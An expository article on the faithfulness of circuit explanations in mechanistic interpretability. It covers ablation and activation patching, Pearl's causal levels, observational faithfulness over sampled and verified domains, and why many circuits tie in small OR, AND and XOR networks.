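# Observational and counterfactual faithfulness of circuit explanations in neural networks

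## What a circuit explanation claims

A circuit explanation attributes a neural network's behaviour to a small part of the network. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of trained networks as well as their outputs. Researchers have proposed circuits for narrow behaviours such as comparing two numbers or picking the right name to end a sentence. Large networks have billions of parameters, so an explanation that lets people ignore most of them is useful if it is faithful, meaning that it matches the network. A circuit may match by giving the same outputs as the network on the same inputs, by responding in the same way when someone changes an internal value, or by accounting for what would have happened if a run had gone differently.

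### A network as a graph

A neural network is a calculation that can be drawn as a graph. Each node takes numbers from the nodes that feed it, combines them using weights set during training, and passes the result along its outgoing edges. A node's value on a particular input is its activation, and one pass from input to output is a run. For example, a small network might have an input x, two hidden nodes P = 2x and Q = x + 1, and an output Z = P + Q. When x = 3, the activations are P = 6 and Q = 4, and the output is 10. When x = 1, they are P = 2 and Q = 2, and the output is 4.

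Language models have graphs of the same form, but with much larger parts. Most of them are transformers, whose main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. Every component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can isolate what one head contributes to the input of a later head and treat that contribution as an edge. Nodes can also be single neurons, whole layers, or "features", which are patterns of activation that correspond to some concept. The model's final output is a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

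*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of this computational graph, with components or features as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges. The full model is the trained network that the circuit is meant to explain, and the environment is the rest of the full model. In the hand-sized network, the path from x through P to Z is a circuit, and its environment is Q and the edges into and out of Q.

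A circuit is always defined for a particular behaviour, which researchers specify in two ways. Some collect prompts that exercise a capability and look for the components that recover the model's performance on them. Others trace how the model produced its output on a single prompt, and the resulting circuit may not apply to other prompts. Barez and colleagues describe these as separate lines of work.

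### Where a behaviour happens, and how

A circuit explanation usually claims that a specific part of the network produces a behaviour, and that this part does so using a specific algorithm.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical circuit that illustrates the difference between claims about location and claims about the algorithm. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high score for "Prize". Saying that only this head and neuron matter is a claim about location, while saying that the head copies "Nobel" and the neuron responds to the pair of words is a claim about the algorithm. The location claim could be true even if the algorithm claim is false. For example, the neuron might respond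 to "Nobel" alone, and the prompt "Nobel Peace" would not reveal this.

The two claims also need different evidence. If a researcher disables the head and "Prize" disappears, the result is evidence about location but provides little evidence about copying. Even the claim about location can be stronger than the experiment supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the aim of circuit discovery, to show that a circuit is a key mediator of a behaviour, with the typical result, that ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the prompts tested. The paper describes this result as an effect of the chosen ablation and "not yet a unique localisation". Barez and colleagues make the related point that an analysis can be incomplete, finding a genuine causal pathway, such as an MLP that retrieves facts about Paris, but missing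 others that contribute to the same answer.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. In the small example network, when x = 3, Q is 4 and the output is 10. Zero ablation sets Q to 0, and the output falls to 6. Mean ablation sets Q to its average over the inputs 1 and 3, which is 3, and the output falls to 9. Resample ablation sets Q to its value on another input. If that input is x = 1, Q becomes 2 and the output falls to 8.

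Heimersheim and Nanda regard mean ablation as slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for such experiments, warns that zero ablation is out of distribution by construction, meaning that it may put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces. That happens here, because Q is nonzero on both inputs.

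Node Z adds two numbers, so nobody can run the path through P alone without deciding what Z should receive in place of Q. Running a circuit by itself therefore means ablating its environment, and on x = 3 the circuit's output is 6, 9 or 8 depending on the replacement. Researchers do the same in large models. The best-known circuit in a language model handles indirect object identification (IOI). Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". The circuit's discoverers specified it as a graph of attention heads and the edges between them. They reported that, with the rest of the model ablated, it accounts for 87% of the logit difference, the gap between the scores of the two names. The post *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* lists six ways in which such ablation experiments vary from one paper to the next, and reports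 that measured faithfulness is highly sensitive to them.

Activation patching is more targeted. The experimenter records activations in one run, copies some of them into a run on a different input, and measures the change in the output. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting, say, the output of one MLP with its saved value, and checks how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every MLP shows which ones matter when the landmark changes.

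The run that shows the behaviour is the clean run, and the contrasting one is the corrupted run. Let x = 3 be clean and x = 1 corrupted in the hand-sized network:

- Noising copies a corrupted value into the clean run. Writing P = 2 over P = 6 lowers the output from 10 to 6.
- Denoising copies a clean value into the corrupted run. Writing P = 6 over P = 2 raises the output from 4 to 8.

Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. In this example, both attribute to P 4 of the 6 points that separate the runs, but only because Z is a plain sum. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the two methods can give very different results and are not mirror images, a point they call underrated.

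Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. If the clean prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the corrupted prompt asks the same about Joe Biden, patching will find components that respond differently to Merkel and Biden. It will miss any component that only represents that the answer is a country, because its activation is the same in both runs.

Either operation can also act on a single edge. Overwriting a node's activation normally affects every later node that receives it. Path patching changes the value that only one of those nodes receives, so the experimenter can tell whether one component affects another directly or through a third.

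### Three kinds of causal question

Ablation and patching are experiments, so causal inference theory, which explains what experiments can and cannot settle, applies to networks with little adjustment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that a network and a distribution of inputs together form a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that determine how each depends on others. The variables are the activations, and the causal graph is the network's computational graph.

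The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Joshi and colleagues give an example of each from a language model that refuses some requests:

- Association concerns what one sees: how does observing one thing change what one should expect of another? In the model, do certain activations tend to accompany refusals?
- Intervention concerns what happens if one sets a value. If a researcher writes a chosen activation into some layer, does the model refuse more often?
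- Counterfactuals concern what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen. On one particular prompt that tricked the model into complying, would it have refused had that activation been different?

Pearl (2018) argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that information from a lower level cannot answer a question at a higher one. Sales records alone do not show what would happen if a shop doubled its price, because customers may react in ways they never did to past prices. A controlled trial does not settle counterfactuals either, because nobody can observe how the patients who received a drug would have fared without it. The refusal example has the same gaps. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. Producing refusals by setting an activation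 does not show that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism.

Unlike a patient, a network can be run again on exactly the same input. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) gives the standard recipe for a counterfactual, which is to infer the background conditions behind the observed outcome (abduction), change the chosen variables (action), and work out the consequences (prediction). For a deterministic network, the background condition is the input, which the researcher already has. To find what the output on x = 3 would have been had Q been 2 instead of 4, the researcher reruns the network with that one change and gets 8.

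Joshi and colleagues nevertheless hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their objection is strongest when the claim is about a concept rather than a number. Rerunning the model with Q set to 2 shows what follows from that change. But to find out what would have happened if the model had recognised a request as harmful, researchers must first establish which activations amount to that recognition, and rerunning the model does not show which ones do.

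### Words with several meanings

"Faithfulness" has no settled definition in this literature. The usual sense is that of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, for whom a circuit is faithful if one can ablate all the edges outside it without changing the model's behaviour on the task. Papers turn this into numbers that point in opposite directions. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) measures the share of performance that the circuit recovers,

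(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the average score on the task, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with all its attention heads ablated. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) averages a distance between the circuit and the model, so that a lower value means a more faithful circuit. Suppose that on every example the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 0. The share is 0.75 and the distance, taken as an absolute difference, is 1. A perfect circuit would get 1 for the share and 0 for the distance.

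Some authors use "faithfulness" to mean more than matching a model's outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) starts from an informal definition of faithfulness as accuracy to the "true reasoning process" behind a model's behaviour, and treats it as a matter of degree. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where they have the same step-by-step mechanism.

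The term "counterfactual" is also ambiguous. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes a "counterfactual explanation" as a minimal change to an input that would alter the model's decision. Such an explanation need not involve any of the model's internal values.

Below, each kind of faithfulness therefore has its own name:

- Observational faithfulness: the circuit and the full model give the same outputs for every input in a stated domain.
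- Ablation-based faithfulness: how much of the full model's behaviour survives when one ablates the environment. Most papers call this simply "faithfulness".
- Interventional faithfulness: changing an internal value has the effect on the full model that the circuit predicts.
- Counterfactual faithfulness: the circuit correctly accounts for what happens when its values, or the environment's, come from a different run.

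Some papers use "interchange intervention" as another name for activation patching. Here it means making the same swap in both the network and a proposed algorithm, then comparing their outputs.

### Two networks with two paths

Two very small networks serve as test cases for all of these notions. In both, the input X is 0 or 1, and two hidden nodes, A and B, each copy X. The output is Y = A OR B in the OR network and Y = A AND B in the AND network. The clean run has X = 1, and the corrupted run has X = 0.

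| Run | X | A | B | Y in the OR network | Y in the AND network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both arrangements have counterparts in real transformers. Heimersheim and Nanda liken an AND gate to a later attention head that depends on an earlier one, and an OR gate to components that work in parallel. In the IOI circuit, for example, when researchers ablate one of the key heads, a backup head that is normally inactive on the task takes over its function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for such cases, in which any one of several pathways is enough to produce the behaviour.

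The behaviour to explain is that Y equals X, and each network has three candidate circuits. The first is the path through A, with B as the environment. The second is the path through B, with A as the environment. The third contains both paths, which leaves nothing in the environment.

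## Observational faithfulness: the same outputs for the same inputs

The plainest test of a circuit treats both the circuit and the full model as black boxes. A researcher gives them the same input and compares the outputs, without looking at anything inside. Write f_M(x) for the full model's output on an input x, f_C(x) for the circuit's output, and D for a stated set of inputs, the domain. The circuit is observationally faithful over D if

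f_C(x) = f_M(x) for every x in D.

Running a circuit means ablating its environment, so f_C depends on both the circuit and the replacement value. In the simplest case, that value is a constant. In the OR network with D = {0, 1}, the path through A passes if B is held at 0, because the output is A OR 0, which equals X on both inputs. It fails at X = 0 if B is held at 1, because the output is then always 1. In the AND network, the path through A passes with B at 1 and fails with B at 0. In each network, the path through B gives the same results as the path through A, with A held constant instead of B. The circuit with both paths always passes, because it is the full model.

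The definition does not specify when two outputs count as the same or which inputs belong to D. Either choice can change whether a circuit qualifies as faithful.

### When two outputs count as the same

Exact equality is too strict for most networks, because removing almost any part shifts the outputs a little. Researchers use looser comparisons:

- Same class, or for a language model the same top token: the circuit and the model give their highest score to the same option.
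- Close logits: the circuit's scores lie within a tolerance δ of the model's.
- Small KL divergence: the researcher turns the scores into probabilities, P for the model and Q for the circuit, and computes Σ P ln(P/Q) over all the options. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question with a single logit z. A positive logit means yes. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z into the probability of yes, shown here in brackets.

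| Full model's logit | Circuit's logit | Same answer? | Logit gap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (0.982) | 3.8 (0.978) | yes | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| 4.0 (0.982) | 0.2 (0.550) | yes | 3.8 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 (0.525) | 2.0 (0.881) | yes | 1.9 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 (0.525) | −0.1 (0.475) | no | 0.2 | 0.005 |

In the first two rows, both circuits output yes, as the model does, but the second circuit gives yes and no nearly equal probability where the model gives yes a probability close to 1. The two circuits would be rated equal if only their answers were compared. The last two rows show that comparing logits is not just a stricter version of comparing answers. When the model gives yes and no nearly equal probability, a circuit that is off by only 0.2 can give the wrong answer, while another that is off by 1.9 gives the right one.

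Similar reversals occur in real circuit discovery. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size found by the same method, and reports pairs in which the circuit with the better KL score performs worse on held-out prompts. In one group of these pairs, when zeros replaced the environment, the circuit with the better KL score performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse. The average includes only pairs with a reversal, so it does not measure how often reversals occur.

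A circuit can also match the model's top token when their output distributions differ. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined a circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. The circuit was run on a million pairs of prompts, with the environment's activations taken from the second prompt of each pair. In the ten worst cases, the KL divergence was between 4.9 and 5.3, compared with a mean of 2.09, but the circuit and the model still had the same top token in all ten. The worst cases paired a first prompt containing a late year such as 94, which few two-digit numbers exceed, with a second prompt containing a very early year, which almost all of them exceed.

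The comparison also affects which circuits a search finds in the first place. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with a small classifier of handwritten digits that has layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons. Their search started from the whole network and tried to remove one neuron at a time, making each removal permanent if the remaining circuit still passed the chosen comparison on three sample images. They repeated it with three comparisons:

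| What the circuit had to preserve | Neurons left, on average |
|---|---|
| The winning class keeps at least half its original lead over the runner-up | 5.2 |
| The score of the correct class stays within 2.0 of the model's | 12.6 |
| The score of every class stays within 4.0 of the model's | 25.6 |

The same search on the same network can therefore give a "circuit" of 5, 13 or 26 neurons, depending on what the researcher wants it to match. Hadad and colleagues call the second comparison "logit difference", but it compares one score across two networks, whereas the logit difference in the IOI work compares two scores within one network. Hadad and colleagues' measure also doesn't constrain the other scores. If the model gives the correct class a score of 5 and a rival class a score of 3, a circuit that gives them 5 and 6 matches perfectly on this measure but predicts the rival class.

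### Which inputs belong to the domain

Enlarging D can only make the test harder, since a circuit that agrees with the model on every input in a set also agrees on every subset. A small network from a proof by Hadad and colleagues serves as an example. It has one input x and three hidden nodes. The first two both compute ReLU(x), which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the third passes x along unchanged. The output is the first node minus the second plus the third, so the first two cancel and the network outputs x.

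If we keep only the first node and set the other two to 0, the circuit outputs ReLU(x). This equals x for every x between 0 and 1, so the circuit is perfectly faithful over that domain. At x = −1, however, it outputs 0 while the full model outputs −1. A circuit that keeps only the third node matches the model everywhere, but no number of tests on inputs between 0 and 1 could distinguish it from the first circuit.

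Researchers usually choose among three input domains. The narrowest contains only the inputs that define the task, such as prompts generated from a template or the examples used in training. A wider one adds the neighbourhood of each input, meaning slightly noisy versions of it, on the reasoning that an explanation should survive changes too small to matter. The widest also includes out-of-distribution inputs, which differ substantially from the training data.

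For language models, the domain is often a distribution over prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit ε-faithful on such a distribution if the pruned model performs nearly as well as the full model on prompts drawn from it, and adds that the circuit is then faithful on any subset of those prompts, up to the same tolerance. This follows if the tolerance applies to each prompt separately, but can fail if it applies to an average. For example, a circuit that is exact on 99 prompts and off by 1 on the hundredth has an average error of 0.01, but an error of 1 on the subset containing only the hundredth prompt.

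The IOI circuit seems to have weak spots of this kind. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found a mean KL divergence of 5.15 between the circuit and GPT-2 small, and a maximum of 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, a "kiss" or a "necklace", and the researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit are dormant in ordinary sentences but become active in romantic ones. Their test was harsher than the usual one because they paired prompts at random, whereas the paired prompts in the original dataset differ only in the names. Some of the divergence may therefore come from unsuitable replacement values. But their prompts mentioned only eight different objects, and they expect larger discrepancies on untested objects.

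Even small changes to the prompt template can lower a circuit's faithfulness. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes IOI circuits found on one variant of the prompt and scores them on others. One circuit, found on sentences with two people, had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on a variant with filler and −0.62 on a variant with three people. These circuits kept only 5% of the model's edges, so a larger circuit might be more faithful across variants. But calling any circuit "the IOI circuit" assumes that the variants form a single domain, and these scores are a reason to check that assumption.

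### An XOR network with every circuit enumerated

In a network with billions of parameters, a failed test may mean only that the search missed a better circuit. The 2026 post series *Which Circuit is it?*, which includes *poking and editing the circuits*, avoids this problem by using a network so small that the experimenters could list every possible circuit.

The network computes XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. It is a multi-layer perceptron with two hidden layers of two neurons each, and each neuron applies tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The output is one logit, positive for 1 and negative for 0. The experimenters trained the network with binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no answers, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the training inputs.

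XOR is defined on only four inputs, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), so functions that compute it correctly can differ greatly on other inputs. For example, the formulas |x₁ − x₂| and x₁ + x₂ − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) both give the correct answer on all four, but at (0.5, 0.5) the first gives 0 and the second gives 1.

The experimenters specified each circuit with a node mask, which lists the neurons to keep, and an edge mask, which lists the connections to keep between them. They ran every combination on the four inputs. Several node masks gave correct answers on all four, each with more than one edge mask. Many of the successful circuits were not contained in one another, so they were not larger and smaller versions of a single circuit. Choosing the circuit with the fewest edges did not single one out either, because some circuits tied for the fewest edges but had different graphs. *Everything,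 Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already reported such ties in small networks trained on Boolean functions.

The experimenters then kept only the circuit with the most edges for each node mask and compared these circuits on harder inputs. Circuits 34 and 44, numbered after their node masks, performed best.

The experimenters first extended the domain by adding noise to the four inputs. Every circuit began to disagree with the full model at some point, but the noise did not usefully distinguish #34 from #44. The logits of #44 appeared to follow the model's more closely than those of #34 near (0,0), but #34 more often gave the same 0 or 1 as the model. The ranking therefore depended on how the circuits were compared with the model, as it does in the table of logits above.

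Next they tested inputs transformed to lie far outside the training range while still having a clear right answer. For instance, multiplying (0,1) by 10 gives (0,10), where the answer should still be 1. Both circuits still behaved much like the full model, so this test didn't favour either one. Only interventions on the internal values favoured #34, and by a small margin.

The experimenters also trained a second network with almost no noise (σ = 0.001). It too learned the four correct answers, but away from those four points its decision boundary, the line between inputs it classes as 0 and as 1, followed the true rule much less closely. Its circuits differed more from one another than the first network's, and which one was best depended on the test. Circuit #44 was more robust to noise than #47, while #47 generalised better to distant inputs. On certain noisy inputs, some circuits were even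 more accurate than the full model. A circuit that is right where the model is wrong is unfaithful on that input, because faithfulness is agreement with the model rather than accuracy at the task.

The experimenters concluded from these two networks that the reliability of observational tests depends on how closely the full model follows the true rule. They reason that training with noise exposes the network to more of the true boundary. When a network has learned that boundary, its circuits are less likely to behave strangely between the test points, so one can extrapolate from agreement on a few inputs with some confidence. Without the noise, behaviour between the points depends on chance details of training.

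The lesson is plausible for extrapolation, but it does not hold for every use of the test. The definition of observational faithfulness does not refer to the true rule, so if a researcher can test every input in D, it makes no difference whether the model is right. The OR network outputs Y = X. If its designer had wanted Y = NOT X, the network would be wrong on both inputs, but each of its circuits would pass or fail as before. A better fit also did not help to choose between circuits. The persistent tie between #34 and #44 arose in the network that had learned XOR well, and the larger differences appeared in the one that had not.

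The evidence is also limited to one toy setting, with two trained networks of the same design and one logic gate. The experimenters call the pattern suggestive and ask for research into when it holds. The pattern would be hard to check in language models, because for most behaviours nobody can write down the true rule.

### Agreement on samples and agreement over a region

A researcher can test every input in a domain of four. Most domains are too large for that, and some, like the noisy neighbourhood of an image, contain infinitely many inputs. Researchers therefore usually test a sample and use statistics to determine how strong a claim about the whole domain it supports.

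uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso work this out for the KL divergence. Suppose a researcher wants an upper bound on the 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of inputs exceed. The researcher measures the divergence on n random inputs, sorts the results, and reads off the value slightly higher up, at the 96% position. That value is too low only if an unusually large share of the sample happened to fall below the true percentile, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of this. For the bound to hold with 95% probability, n must be at least 1,282. A bound on the 99.9th percentile, with a margin of 0.05 percentage points and 99.9% probability, takes 31,236 inputs. Either number is within reach for a language model. However, the bound does not limit how badly the circuit may fail on the remaining 5%, or 0.1%, and no larger sample would remove that gap entirely.

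A proof can remove it. Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification, a family of methods for proving that a network has some property on every input in a region. They start with a few images and draw a neighbourhood around each, consisting of all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a radius ε. A circuit is input-robust if, for every image z in these neighbourhoods,

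‖f_C(z) − f_M(z)‖ ≤ δ,

with the environment fixed at a constant, which is zero in their experiments. This is observational faithfulness over a continuous domain, with a tolerance of δ.

Verification software normally examines one network, so the researchers combine the circuit and the full model into one. They make a copy of the circuit, fix the missing parts at their constant, and join the copy to the full model so that both receive the same input. The combined network outputs both sets of scores. The verifier then searches the region for an input that makes the two sets differ by more than δ. It computes bounds on the outputs over the whole region and divides the problem into smaller cases if the bounds are too loose. If it can rule out such an input, it has proved that the circuit and the model agree to within δ throughout the region.

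They built this check into the search that removes components one by one, and compared the resulting circuits with those from the ordinary search, which tests only the sample images. The components were neurons in the digit classifier and filters (small pattern detectors) in the other three networks. The outputs compared were the score of the correct class or, for TaxiNet, a network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway, the predicted value.

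| Network | Size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Size of proved circuits | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

For four out of five digit circuits that matched the model on the sample images, the verifier found a nearly identical image on which the circuit's score for the correct class differed from the model's by more than 2.0. The guarantee holds over the whole region for every proved circuit, because the search rejected any removal that broke it. The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but each took minutes to find rather than a fraction of a second.

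The contrast is partly due to a weak baseline. The ordinary search tested each circuit on three images but never on noisy versions of them, so a search that sampled the neighbourhoods might have closed part of the gap. Hadad and colleagues also write that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break the sampled circuits, but this overstates their results. When the radius was reduced, 46% of the sampled digit circuits held at 0.005 and 73.7% of the photograph circuits held at 0.007.

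Widening the domain can make the proved circuits nearly as large as the network. At a radius of 0.05, none of the sampled digit circuits held, and the proved circuits grew to an average of almost 29 of the 34 neurons in the network's three layers. For TaxiNet, doubling the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average from 6.8 to 7.9 of the 8 filters. A circuit that contains nearly the whole network is faithful, but people can no longer use it to learn which parts to ignore. Anyone who wants a small circuit may have to accept a narrow domain, and should state that domain.

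These guarantees are currently available only for small networks. Verifying networks of this type exactly is NP-hard, so the time required can grow very quickly with network size. Even on these small networks, the verifier sometimes reached its 45-second limit without an answer. The researchers acknowledge that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, so claims of observational faithfulness for large language models still apply only to sampled inputs.

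Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee that does extend to GPT-2 small, but it covers something else. Their concern is that a search given slightly different examples of the same behaviour may return a different circuit. They delete examples at random, run the search on what is left, and repeat this many times. A component is certified as in or out of the circuit if the runs agree often enough, and otherwise they abstain from a decision on it. With high confidence, the certified decisions would then stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

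r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

τ is the required level of agreement and p is the probability of deleting each example. With τ = 0.99 and p = 0.9, for instance, r is 6.

This protects against choosing examples that happen to represent the domain poorly. It does not prove that the circuit's outputs match the model's on any input, because a search could return the same unfaithful circuit every time. In the experiments, though, the certified circuits were often more accurate than the ordinary ones, including on images unlike those used to find them.

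### Refuting a circuit and predicting the model

Observational tests are most reliable for rejecting circuits. A single input in D on which the outputs differ by more than the tolerance is enough, and the test requires no knowledge of the network's internals. In the AND network, for example, with B held at 0, the input X = 1 refutes the claim that the path through A produces the behaviour. The same path passes with B held at 1, so a researcher who rejects a circuit this way should report which values were used for the environment.

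A circuit that passes can stand in for the full model inside D, but how much it predicts depends on the comparison it passed. Suppose a proof shows that each of the circuit's class scores stays within 4.0 of the model's throughout a region. If the circuit's top class leads by more than 8 on an image in that region, the model must choose the same class, because the model's score for that class can be at most 4 lower and its score for any other class at most 4 higher. A proof that covers only the correct class's score bounds that score but doesn't determine which class wins. If the evidence is a sample, the prediction holds for most inputs drawn in the same way but may fail on a particular one.

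Observational faithfulness doesn't require the circuit to work as the model does. In the OR network, the path through A gives the correct output for every input when the rest of the network is held at 0, and so does the path through B. No input can therefore distinguish between the two paths.

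## Why many circuits pass the input-output test

The two paths in the OR network tie because the test compares only outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such ties as a failure of identifiability. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available data could determine a single value for it. The paper extends the term to explanations of networks and gives a framework for checking whether a test can single out one explanation.

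### A test as a set of questions

The framework defines a test by three choices:

- E is the set of candidate explanations, such as all the subgraphs of a network.
- μ is a probability distribution over questions about the network. An input-output test asks only what the network outputs on a given input, while other tests ask what it would output if someone set an internal value.
- D measures the error between two answers. (In the previous section, D stood for a set of inputs.)

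For a question q, write T(q) for the full model's answer and S_e(q) for the answer that explanation e predicts. The expected error of e is

L(e) = Σ μ(q) · D(T(q), S_e(q)),

summed over all the questions. The test is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest expected error. Researchers may declare some differences harmless in advance, such as a rotation of the coordinates that describe a layer's activations. Explanations that differ only in this way then count as one.

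Two other problems can arise besides a tie. If even the lowest L is high, no candidate in E fits the network well. If a researcher estimates L from a small sample, the estimate may rank the candidates wrongly. More data would correct that ranking, but it cannot break a tie in L itself, because L is already an average over every question in μ.

In the OR network, E contains the four circuits {A}, {B}, {A, B} and ∅, the empty circuit. Every node outside the circuit stays at 0. The only question is what the network outputs given X. D is the probability that the circuit's output differs from the network's. Suppose X is 1 with probability 1/2.

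| Circuit | Output at X = 0 | Output at X = 1 | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | – |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Three circuits tie at zero error, so the test is not identifiable. This result also depends on the replacement value. If the environment were set to 1, only {A, B} would have zero error, so the test would be identifiable. In the AND network, each replacement value gives the opposite result.

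A researcher can also get a unique winner by considering too few candidates. If E contained only {A} and ∅, {A} would win, even though B does exactly the same thing. The framework allows such a short list, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report it so that readers can treat the restriction as an assumption rather than a finding.

### Why preferring the smallest circuit does not help

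An obvious way to break the tie is to choose the smallest circuit that passes. This rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B}, and a short proof shows that no similar preference can choose between them:

1. Swap the names of A and B. Both nodes copy X, and A OR B is the same as B OR A, so the network is unchanged.
2. The question "what is the output, given X?" mentions neither node, so μ is unchanged too.
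3. The swap turns {A} into {B}. Since neither the network nor the questions have changed, the two circuits must have the same expected error.
4. Swapping names does not change a circuit's size either. Any score that combines error and size therefore gives {A} and {B} the same value.

Adding a penalty of 0.1 per node gives {A} and {B} a score of 0.1 each, {A, B} a score of 0.2 and ∅ a score of 0.5, so {A} and {B} still tie. The same is true of any preference that ignores the names of the nodes, including one for fewer edges or a shorter description. A rule such as "take whichever node comes first in the list" would break the tie, but its choice would depend on how the nodes were numbered.

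Preferring small circuits also rules out the best candidate in this network, {A, B}. It is the only circuit that contains both paths the network uses, and the only one that still has zero error once μ includes questions about setting A or B. When μ includes only input-output questions, the paper recommends reporting all the tied circuits, which here means saying that either path is enough.

The proof relies on an exact symmetry, which trained networks rarely have. If one path had an extra node, the smallest circuit would be unique. But one extra node seems like a poor reason to reject a path that produces the same result. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* raises this objection to choosing explanations by size.

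### Counting the circuits in small networks

That paper tested how common ties are without a built-in symmetry by training multi-layer perceptrons small enough to check every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. Each circuit was run on its own, with every node and edge outside it removed, and was called perfect if it gave the right answer on all of the validation data. The full model was also right on XOR, so every perfect circuit agreed with it. The search found 85 perfect circuits.

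To work out how each perfect circuit computes XOR, the researchers tried to read each neuron as a logic gate. They chose a threshold for each neuron and counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. A reading of the whole circuit is consistent if every neuron's gate, applied to the 0s and 1s of the neurons that feed it, gives that neuron's own 0 or 1. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

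A circuit with 24 readings, taken from another XOR network, shows how different thresholds produce different readings. The activation of one first-layer neuron is lowest on the input (1,1), higher on (0,1) and (1,0), and highest on (0,0). With a threshold of −0.003, only (1,1) counts as 0, so the neuron computes NAND ("not both"). With a threshold of 0.321, only (0,0) counts as 1, so the same neuron computes NOR ("neither"). Each choice leads to a consistent reading of the whole circuit, because the gates assigned to later neurons change to match.

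The output neuron is ambiguous for another reason. In one pair of readings, it receives two values, u and v, and outputs 1 only when u is 0 and v is 1. No input makes both values 0, so the gate could be "NOT u" or "v AND NOT u", which differ only in that case.

Larger networks had far more readings. The researchers trained networks on single logic gates, with k neurons in each of the two hidden layers, and added up the readings of all the perfect circuits in each network. As k rose from 2 to 5, the median total rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading.

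These totals are lower bounds for two reasons. First, the number of circuits grows so quickly with network width that the researchers tested only those that left out more than 30% of the network's components. The larger circuits they skipped tend to have the most readings, since each additional neuron multiplies the possible combinations. Second, they matched each gate to a single neuron, so they missed any reading in which several neurons jointly represent one value.

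Training a network on more tasks reduced the number of explanations. With k fixed at 3, the researchers trained networks to compute between one and six gates in parallel, with the same two inputs and a separate output for each gate. The number of explanations fell significantly between one gate and four, then showed no significant change. The researchers had expected a decline, reasoning that a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each. This gives some reason to hope for fewer competing explanations in language models, which perform a great many tasks. But language models also have vastly more components, and in these experiments wider networks had more explanations.

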